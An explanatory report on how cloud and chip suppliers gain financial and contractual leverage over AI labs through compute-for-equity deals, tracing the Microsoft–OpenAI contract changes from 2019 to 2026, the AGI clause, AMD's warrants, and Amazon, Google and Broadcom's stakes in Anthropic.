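# Compute-for-Equity and Cloud Partnership Deals: How Suppliers of Computing Power Gain Control over AI Labs

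## What is a compute-for-equity deal, and why do AI labs make them?

In a compute-for-equity deal, an AI lab (a company that develops artificial intelligence) gets computing power from a supplier and pays for it partly in shares or similar rights. "Compute" means processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, on which labs train and run their models. The supplier is usually a cloud provider, a company that rents out this capacity over the internet. The three most important for this report are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Microsoft made the best-known deal of this kind with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, beginning in 2019, and in 2023 Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Besides money and chips, such deals can include a promise by the lab to buy from one supplier, and can give the supplier access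 to the lab's technology and a say in some of its decisions.

The deals are worth studying because of those extra terms, which a lab that depends on its supplier may find hard to refuse. The problem is worst for nonprofits such as LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. LawZero works on non-agentic AI, which is designed to explain and predict without having goals or acting in the world. It needs chips as any lab does, but it has no shares to sell, so a supplier that wants something in return has to ask for something other than equity.

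Most public knowledge of the contracts comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

### What compute costs, and who sells it

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through a large group of chips. Running the trained model to answer a user's prompt, called inference, takes far less computation per answer than training does, but the total cost grows with every user. Both jobs need chips that do many calculations in parallel and pass the results to one another quickly. Because these chips need specialised networking, cooling and a great deal of electricity, in practice a lab rents part of a data centre.

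Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Labs can need even more than this, because the run that produces a released model is a small part of the work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

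Revenue did not cover the labs' costs. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Compute alone therefore cost about one and a half times what the company earned. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cited reports that OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 but burned $2.5 billion in cash.

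AI compute has few sellers. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud providers. Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD sell hardware outright, but at the time of the FTC staff report, labs could get chips designed by Amazon, Google or Microsoft only by renting them through that company's cloud.

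In 2023, even labs with money waited months for AI servers at the big cloud providers. One developer told reporters that access was impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance. A cloud provider that invests in a lab gives it both cash and a place in the queue for servers.

A shortage of cash probably explains the deals of 2023 better than those of 2026, at least for the two largest independent labs. In August 2026, Campbell Hutcheson argued in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, using Anthropic as a case study, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. But the suppliers' finances were strained. Epoch AI had found two months earlier that capital spending at the five large owners was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Small labs and nonprofits are still usually short of cash.

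### The forms a deal can take

The simplest form is a gift of compute credits, which the recipient can spend only on one provider's services. The provider takes no shares, but it gains a user whose software now runs on its systems. The credits also cost the provider less than their face value. If half the price of its services is margin, $1 million of credits costs about $500,000 to honour. The effect of credits on competition is unresolved, and FTC staff listed it as a question for future work when they published their study.

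In most of the large deals, the provider buys a stake in the lab, and the lab promises to buy a set amount of the provider's services over a set period (committed spend). The provider may hold back part of its investment as a milestone tranche, which it pays only when the lab reaches a stated target.

A supplier can also lend the lab money for capacity, or deliver hardware now and collect payment later. Either way, it becomes a creditor with no claim on the lab's future profits. A convertible note begins as a loan and can turn into shares, often when the lab next raises money. Until it converts, the lender normally can't vote as a shareholder, though a loan agreement can restrict what the lab does.

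In October 2025 a supplier gave equity to an AI lab instead of receiving it. AMD, a chip maker that competes with Nvidia, gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, OpenAI may buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, which The Decoder estimates is about ten percent of the company. The shares vest (become available to OpenAI) in steps. The first step comes after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips (measured by the electrical power the hardware draws), which is all that OpenAI committed to buy. The last step requires purchases of six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the final step, and OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions. The warrant expires on 5 October 2030.

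At $600 a share, the whole package would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for it. The warrant is in effect a volume rebate that AMD pays in its own stock. AMD (2025) announced that it expected tens of billions of dollars in revenue from the agreement, and RTÉ noted at the time that nobody had explained how OpenAI would pay. OpenAI may sell the AMD shares once it has them, so a rising share price could help it pay. But if OpenAI stops at two gigawatts, it forfeits the shares due at later steps, so it has a reason to keep buying from AMD even if a better chip appears elsewhere.

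AMD made a similar deal with Meta in February 2026, with the same number of shares, the same six gigawatts and the same top price target, according to the copy of its filing at Boardroom Alpha. Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, reported that AMD took a non-cash charge of $1.1 billion for the two warrants in the third quarter of 2026, as deliveries began, and calculated that OpenAI and Meta could together end up with about a sixth of the company. AMD's deal with Anthropic followed the usual arrangement, in which the supplier invests in the lab. AMD agreed in July 2026 to supply two gigawatts and invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*.

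### Circular spending

When a supplier invests in a lab and the lab spends the money on the supplier's services, the cash returns to where it started. The FTC staff call this circular spending. It makes the stake cheaper than its price, and a short formula gives the size of the effect. Let *I* be the amount the provider invests, *S* the amount the lab commits to spend on the provider's cloud, and *m* the provider's gross margin, the share of each dollar of sales left after the cost of delivering the service. Leaving aside the timing of payments:

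net cash cost of the stake = *I* − *mS*

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to make its first investment in Anthropic, of up to $4 billion (Confino, 2023, *What is Anthropic?*). Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, according to press reports cited by FTC staff. Amazon does not publish its margin on this business, but suppose it is 50% and Amazon invests the full $4 billion. AWS would then spend $2 billion of Anthropic's payments on servers, power and staff and keep the other $2 billion, so the net cost of Amazon's stake would be 4 − 0.5 × 4 = $2 billion.

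The stake's cost depends heavily on the assumed margin. At a margin of 30% it costs $2.8 billion, and at 70% it costs $1.2 billion. More spending also lowers the cost. Once *S* reaches *I*/*m*, here $8 billion, the provider has recovered its whole investment and still holds the stake. Later deals may have passed that point. Amazon's April 2026 agreement with Anthropic pairs up to $25 billion of new investment with more than $100 billion of AWS spending over ten years, according to Briefs' *Amazon Just Put Another $25 Billion Into Anthropic* (2026). At that ratio, any margin above 25% would recover the full investment.

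The stake costs Amazon more once timing is taken into account. Amazon invests early but earns its margin later, as Anthropic spends, and a dollar of margin in year five is worth less than a dollar paid out today. If Amazon pays everything at the start, Anthropic spends $800 million at the end of each year, and the discount rate is 10% a year, the net cost rises from $2 billion to about $2.5 billion.

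The other correction is larger and harder to measure. Margin on Anthropic's spending reduces the cost of the stake only if Amazon would not have earned it anyway. Anthropic might have rented from AWS without the investment, or another customer might have rented the same servers. Amazon said in October 2024 that nearly every company in the business had less AI capacity than demand. If Amazon would have rented out the servers anyway, the stake's economic cost was close to the full $4 billion, regardless of the cash flows. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the cost in a shortage and a fair estimate when the capacity would otherwise go unused.

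### What the FTC staff saw

The FTC conducted the study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. It asked for the agreements, the reasons for them, their practical effects on matters such as product releases and oversight, and analyses of competition. The companies supplied documents through September 2024, and FTC staff added public information up to January 2025.

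The report deliberately covers only three partnerships and no outside firms, and the staff state that it is neither a legal nor an economic analysis. They removed names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often learn that "one CSP" (cloud service provider) held a certain right or opinion, but not which CSP it was. The contracts have also changed a great deal since.

All five commissioners voted to publish the staff report, but two rejected its discussion of possible effects on competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that so brief a study of three deals could not support broad conclusions and advised readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined him but credited the staff with the most detailed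 picture of the partnerships to date. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the report's account of the contract terms, which is more useful to anyone negotiating such a deal.

The staff's two tables of money come from press reports and company announcements rather than from the confidential documents. Together they give this picture as of January 2025:

| Partnership | Reported investment | Lab's reported spending commitment |
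|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions", with no public figure |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment linked to the second $4 billion of investment |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. At the same assumed margin of 50%, Google's net cash cost is about $1 billion.

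Based on internal documents, several of the companies appear to have treated the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although at least one has said publicly that they are separate because different teams handle them. One cloud provider put the chance of a large cloud commitment first on its list of strategic reasons for the partnership.

In another document, a provider reasoned that its commitment to a lab had little downside because, if the lab ran out of money, the provider could resell the capacity it had built or use it internally. Unlike an ordinary investor, a cloud provider still has a working data centre if the start-up fails and its shares become worthless.

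The reasoning is sound while demand holds, and there are plenty of other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The reasoning is weaker in a general slump, when a large lab would be most likely to default and second-hand capacity would be hardest to sell. Specialisation also lowers the resale value. Microsoft designed its 2020 supercomputer specifically to train OpenAI's models, and the FTC staff suggest that other developers might find it hard to adapt to it.

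### What the labs get

One reason AI labs make these deals is the scale of computing power they need. In internal documents provided to an FTC staff inquiry, one company said it believed that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and that partnering with a cloud provider was an important way to secure enough compute to do so. OpenAI, for example, had exclusive use of a supercomputer that Microsoft built for it and described as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed in the world. OpenAI could hardly have built such a machine itself on its 2020 income.

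The next advantage is price, though the size of the saving is uncertain. Cloud providers discount their services for any customer who makes a long-term commitment. Google advertised about 56% off certain AI servers for a three-year commitment, while one industry guide called 6% reasonable for a customer who commits $1 million a year to AWS. Some partner labs got discounts significantly larger than some of the advertised ones. The staff did not collect the rates that other big customers negotiate in private, so the study cannot separate savings due to the partnership from savings due to the size of the order. One provider complained internally that steep discounts led a few large customers to hoard scarce chips.

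A discount also raises the cost of the provider's stake. If a service lists at $100 and costs $50 to deliver, a 30% discount cuts the provider's margin from 50% to about 29%. The net cost of Amazon's stake in the example above then rises from $2 billion to almost $2.9 billion, and the lab in effect receives the difference as cheaper compute.

Labs also get help from their providers' engineers. Training runs across thousands of chips fail often and for obscure reasons, and the partner labs met regularly with their providers' specialists to resolve problems that were holding up their work. An ordinary customer might pay extra for that level of support. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other's teams, which lets each company learn from the other.

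The last reason labs make these deals is to reach customers. Each of the three cloud providers runs a platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock, where businesses can choose among AI models and pay through their existing cloud account. A lab whose models appear there can reach companies that its own sales staff might not. LexisNexis, which sells research services to law firms and had long been an AWS customer, built a legal assistant through Bedrock with Anthropic's models. But a lab can sell through a provider's platform without the provider owning shares in it. LexisNexis's chief technology officer, Jeff Reihl, told Fortune (2023) that LexisNexis had started working with Anthropic before AWS invested.

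## What did Microsoft gain from OpenAI, and how have the terms changed since 2019?

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and the two companies have changed their contract at least five times. The terms are unusually well known because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of its largest early donors, filed a lawsuit claiming that it had abandoned its charitable purpose with Microsoft's help. Musk lost in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), but by then the case had made contracts, board memos and sworn testimony public.

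### A nonprofit with something to sell

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Under a modest first arrangement in 2016, it got discounted computing power from Microsoft and named Microsoft as a sponsor. By 2017 the founders had come to believe that donors would not give enough capital to reach their goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. In talks about a for-profit structure, he insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests. He left the board in February 2018 after the founders could not agree.

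A nonprofit has no shares, so in March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that investors could buy into and that the nonprofit controlled. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed billions of dollars for cloud compute, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure let it raise the money while serving its mission.

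The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and other backers were willing to invest billions but not to donate them, and that they received no votes on management decisions.

But the safeguards dealt mainly with votes and payouts, and Microsoft got most of its influence by contract. The new company also held what a supplier would want. OpenAI had transferred to it all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit, according to the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* on FindLaw. A year before the transfer, when OpenAI's Sam Altman first described plans for a commercial venture, Microsoft's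 chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that others could build a closed, for-profit one on top of it.

### The first three billion dollars

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP in return for a convertible partnership interest and a right to profits of up to $20 billion. Under a second contract, the Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement, Microsoft would build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models and would be the exclusive cloud supplier. OpenAI's nonprofit signed this contract along with its subsidiary, so the exclusivity applied to both. Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, and OpenAI could not make that model open source during that time.

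Public statements described the deal in milder terms. Microsoft (2019) announced that it would be OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercialising new technology. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product would have changed its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019), OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, said that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology. He also disclosed that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the subsidiary and was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not yet taken up. OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's profit cap. According to the later court record, it was 20 times the investment, a fifth of the first investors' cap.

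In this bargain, OpenAI got the 2020 supercomputer, which Microsoft built for OpenAI's exclusive use. That September, Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, and Musk said publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Some people at Microsoft may have held a similar view. Notes from a meeting of its executives that October contain the words "we are effectively owning", which the judge presumed referred to OpenAI.

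Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021, with the right to redeem up to $12 billion. It also promised more supercomputing capacity, and OpenAI expanded Microsoft's rights to commercialise the results.

### The 2023 extension

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two months later Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion more, with a right to redeem up to $60 billion, and again the companies traded more supercomputing capacity for wider rights to the technology. The three caps add up to the figure that drew most attention at the trial:

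20 + 12 + 60 = $92 billion, on $13 billion invested

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) traced the same $92 billion total to Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023. The cap would rise by 20% a year from January 2025. Musk's lawyer applied the increase to the whole $92 billion, which would then more than double in four years. The court order applies it only to the $60 billion from 2023, which would bring the total to about $156 billion over the same period.

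The nonprofit's claim was much smaller. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that OpenAI would have to earn $275 billion before every investor reached its cap. The nonprofit's share of that was $6.08 billion, or about 2.2%, because the agreement valued the intellectual property it had contributed at $60.8 million. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reported that Schizer also said each annual increase for investors came out of the residual profits the nonprofit would receive at the end.

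Money was only part of what Microsoft received. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that access to the technology was central to its willingness to invest. By Piedmont Exedra (2026)'s account of the testimony, the three deals gave Microsoft these things:

- OpenAI's "know-how" and an "exclusive" licence to build commercial products on its technology, though OpenAI kept the right to sell products too;
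- a right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, rising later to one for every ten OpenAI employees;
- a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how it commercialised the technology;
- payments for Azure, a share of profits and a return on its equity.

Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reports that Nadella maintained the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but not control of OpenAI. Later events tested that distinction, most of all in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, by then its chief executive, and reinstated him within days.

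Microsoft also came to depend on OpenAI. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so it diverted scarce computing capacity from its own AI teams and left much of the core development to OpenAI. GeekWire reported that in April 2022, while preparing the $10 billion deal, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to end up like IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software of its early personal computers, and Microsoft outgrew it. The broad licence and the embedded engineers make sense as protection against a similar outcome with OpenAI.

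### The AGI clause

Microsoft's rights under the 2019 deal covered OpenAI's technology short of AGI, but not AGI itself. This exclusion was supposed to let OpenAI take corporate money early on without giving a corporation the technology that its mission was about.

The clause's effect depends on how AGI is defined, and the charter's definition leaves a lot of room for argument, since people can disagree about which work is economically valuable and what counts as outperforming humans. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) cites a report by The Information that the 2023 agreement added a financial threshold. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion.

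The threshold made the clause much better at protecting an investor's return than a charity's mission, because Microsoft would lose access to new technology only once OpenAI could pay it in full. That point was also years away, since OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The Decoder also relayed a claim from The Information's source that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. This is hard to reconcile with the trial evidence that Microsoft gained rights to post-AGI technology only in 2025.

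Even so, the clause gave OpenAI some leverage. Until October 2025, the contract had no independent check on a declaration of AGI, so Microsoft faced at least a theoretical risk that OpenAI would make one and a court would have to decide whether it was right.

### 2025: Microsoft trades exclusivity for equity

In late 2024 Microsoft invested a further $750 million. In January 2025 it gave up its position as OpenAI's only compute supplier but kept a right of first refusal. OpenAI could buy capacity from another supplier, such as Oracle, only if Microsoft declined to match the offer.

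This change loosened Microsoft's control, because Microsoft could no longer decline to supply capacity and also stop others from supplying it. But a right of first refusal also discourages rival offers. A competing supplier spends months planning sites and power for a bid, knowing that Microsoft will take the contract if the terms are attractive and leave it if they are not. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Microsoft also remained the only cloud provider able to offer OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

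The larger change came on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to do this, and OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of their new contract.

Microsoft exchanged its capped claim for ordinary equity, which had no limit on returns. It held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, or almost ten times what it had invested. Under the old terms, its total return could not have exceeded about $110 billion at that point, even if the first 20% increase in the cap had applied to its whole investment, and it would have had to wait for OpenAI to earn the money.

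OpenAI also committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, though the announcement did not include a period for the spending. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy compute from any provider without offering Microsoft the business first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, would end in 2030, or earlier if OpenAI reached AGI. But the contract's definition of research excluded model weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft therefore kept its rights to these through 2032, which gave it access to everything it would need to run OpenAI's models itself.

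OpenAI could no longer trigger the AGI clause alone, because a panel of independent experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive licence, Azure's exclusive right to host the API, the revenue share and the rights to research, but Microsoft would no longer lose access to the models. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, a limit on computing power applied, but the limit was well above the scale of the leading systems of the time.

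OpenAI gained some freedoms in return. It could release certain models with open weights and sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud. It could also develop products with other companies and run them anywhere, except for API products, which had to run on Azure.

How the nonprofit fared depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Call that total *V*, in billions of dollars. Under the 2023 terms the nonprofit would have received its $6.08 billion plus everything above $275 billion. After the conversion it held 26% of the company. The two are equal when

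6.08 + (*V* − 275) = 0.26*V*, so *V* ≈ 363

The nonprofit's new stake is worth more than its old terms would have paid as long as OpenAI is worth less than about $363 billion. If all the investors' caps had grown by 20% a year for four years, that break-even point would be around $760 billion. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. The comparison is rough because it ignores timing and later dilution, and OpenAI might never have raised the money to grow this much while investors' returns were capped. Still, the nonprofit gave up the extra money it would have received if OpenAI became extremely successful, which in 2019 had been the main argument for capping investors' returns.

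### The dispute over Amazon

Four months later, on 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. Amazon would invest up to $50 billion, and OpenAI expanded its existing $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years. AWS also became the only outside cloud allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to manage teams of AI agents. OpenAI committed to use two gigawatts of capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip (OpenAI, 2026).

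The deal centred on the Stateful Runtime Environment, a product that AWS would offer through Bedrock. An ordinary API call is stateless, meaning that the customer's software has to send all the necessary context with each request because the service keeps nothing from the previous one. An agent that works on a task for hours has to retain what its tools returned, wait for a person's approval and resume after an interruption. A stateful environment stores the information the agent needs to do this between steps.

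The design had technical reasons, but *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* pointed out that the distinction also served a legal purpose. Azure had exclusive rights to host OpenAI's stateless APIs, and a runtime environment arguably fell outside those rights. On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their agreements had always allowed partnerships of this kind, and that any stateless calls arising from the work with Amazon would run on Azure.

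The two commitments were hard to reconcile. Even in an environment that stores information between steps, an agent must still send text to a model and get text back at each step. If those exchanges counted as stateless calls, they had to run on Azure, but if they counted as part of the environment, they could run on Amazon's chips. In the second case, a customer might be able to get almost everything the API offered without using Azure.

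The Financial Times later reported that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI, because people inside the company thought the Amazon deal infringed Microsoft's exclusive rights. In April OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo that the original partnership with Microsoft had limited OpenAI's ability to reach business customers, according to a CNBC report that Quartz summarised. Many large companies buy their software through a single cloud, and those on AWS could not get OpenAI's main models there, although Anthropic's were already available through Amazon's Bedrock service.

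### April 2026: the exclusivity ends

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms in a new agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products launch there first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the same day that OpenAI's models would be available on Bedrock, Amazon's AI model service, within weeks.

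In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* noted that neither company had disclosed the size of those payments, so outsiders cannot work out which company gained more cash.

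OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to CNBC's source, and the payments will continue through 2030 up to a total cap. The Information put the cap at $38 billion. At a 20% rate, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue, so the cap helps OpenAI only if its sales grow very quickly. Microsoft gains because the payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Under the October terms, they would have stopped once the panel verified AGI. Willison concluded from the same phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied.

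The table sets out how the main terms moved.

| Date | Who may supply OpenAI's compute | Microsoft's rights to the technology | Microsoft's financial claim | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Exclusive licence to one model for a year | $1 billion invested, returns up to $20 billion | Microsoft has no rights to it |
| March 2021 | Microsoft only | Wider commercial rights | $2 billion more, returns up to $12 billion more | As before |
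| January 2023 | Microsoft only | Wider again, with embedded engineers | $10 billion more, returns up to $60 billion more, rising 20% a year from 2025 | As before, with AGI reportedly tied to about $100 billion in profits |
| January 2025 | Others, if Microsoft declines to match their offer | API sold only through Azure | As before | As before |
| October 2025 | Anyone, plus an extra $250 billion of Azure purchases | Models and products to 2032, exclusive until AGI | About 27% of the shares, no cap on returns, and a revenue share | After expert verification, exclusivity, revenue share and research rights end |
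| April 2026 | Anyone, with Azure as primary cloud | Models and products to 2032, non-exclusive | Shares, plus 20% of revenue to 2030 up to a reported $38 billion | Nothing in the published terms |

### Why Microsoft gave way, and what it kept

In 2019 OpenAI had little to bargain with. Nadella testified that nobody else was willing to back the lab, and OpenAI accepted exclusivity in return for $1 billion and a supercomputer. By 2026 Amazon was offering up to $50 billion, and AMD had offered its own shares to win OpenAI's orders. Once suppliers competed for OpenAI's business, exclusivity meant giving up much more than before, and the lab had a credible alternative if Microsoft refused to change the terms.

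OpenAI had also become one of Microsoft's most important customers. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI, and at the end of that year OpenAI owed it $6 billion, equal to about three months of that revenue. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports these figures from Microsoft's annual filing. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. A lawsuit would have set Microsoft against its largest AI customer, and damages would have come partly from OpenAI, in which Microsoft held more than a quarter of the shares.

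Limits on Microsoft's capacity probably mattered as well, though the evidence is thinner. Nadella's remarks about scarce computing power concerned the earlier years, and the later evidence is indirect. The April agreement provides for cases in which Microsoft cannot support an OpenAI product, and by then capital spending at the big cloud companies was close to exceeding the cash from their operations. An exclusive supplier has to meet all of its customer's demand or hold the customer back, and OpenAI's demand had grown so large that Microsoft may not have wanted to finance it alone.

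Both companies made concessions. Microsoft got its best terms in October 2025, when OpenAI could not complete its restructuring without it. Those terms included uncapped equity, rights that survive AGI and the $250 billion commitment. Microsoft conceded most in April 2026, when OpenAI expected money from Amazon and wanted to honour the Amazon contract. OpenAI was also preparing to list on the stock market, and filed confidentially in June. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) reports that market watchers counted the fifth of revenue owed to Microsoft among OpenAI's structural problems. A fixed end date and a cap are easier to explain to new shareholders than an obligation that lasts until a panel recognises AGI.

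Over seven years Microsoft lost most of its power to stop OpenAI from dealing with others, but it kept nearly all the terms that earn it money. Microsoft is paid when OpenAI runs its models on Azure, and it also earned a share of OpenAI's revenue from sales on other clouds. The February statement specified that the revenue share had always included those sales. If the partnership deteriorated, Microsoft would still have a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. OpenAI also accepted a smaller exclusivity restriction when it made AWS the only outside distributor of Frontier.

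Press reports in late October 2026 described the same basic terms. Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September, about 11% of its total revenue and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising (Bishop, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, 2026). OpenAI's $250 billion cloud commitment still stood (24matins, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*, 2026). Even if all $10 billion were cloud spending, OpenAI would need more than six years at that rate to meet the commitment.

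## What rights do Amazon, Google and Broadcom hold in Anthropic?

Microsoft's terms with OpenAI became public largely through a lawsuit. Anthropic disclosed its equivalent terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The 33 exhibits include five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google and the chip maker Broadcom.

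The share sale closed on 20 November. It covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of the total, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The private purchases changed some of the terms in the October filing, so the table shows the position after the sale.

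| Supplier | Money received | Money still available | Compute Anthropic agreed to buy | What the supplier holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion tied to capacity milestones | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | 14.6% of the shares, non-voting |
| Google | About $20 billion in 2026, after smaller sums from 2023 on | Up to $10 billion until December 2030, subject to revenue targets and other conditions | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | 13.4% of the shares, non-voting |
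| Broadcom | About $1 billion | Up to $42 billion in notes, usable only for chip rent | $125.2 billion over a five-year lease | Non-voting shares, plus any notes Anthropic issues |

### Amazon's notes, shares and milestones

Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it made two $5 billion purchases of non-voting preferred shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Preferred shareholders are usually paid before ordinary shareholders if a company fails or is sold.

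The notes were by far the better investment. They paid no interest, but they converted at prices evidently set when Anthropic was worth much less. Notes with a face value of $6.2 billion were still outstanding in the October filing. On 30 September, Anthropic recorded them at $130.5 billion and Amazon at $146.2 billion, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Amazon recorded the notes and its preferred shares at a combined $238.7 billion.

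Anthropic has to record any rise in the value of its notes as a cost, which led to a charge of $94.3 billion over nine months, although no cash left the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismissed the resulting headline loss because the notes were in practice already shares. Amazon, by contrast, booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune (2026).

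Amazon's remaining notes had not converted earlier because the new shares would have taken its stake above a 12% limit. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the agreements limit Amazon to 12% and Google to 14.99%, but that each investor can waive its own limit. Amazon's notes converted as Anthropic went public, and the final prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6%. Amazon therefore seems to have waived the limit, unless the contract counts shares differently from the prospectus. The limit does little to protect Anthropic because Amazon can waive it. It is more useful to Amazon, which can choose how large a stake to hold for purposes such as accounting and merger review.

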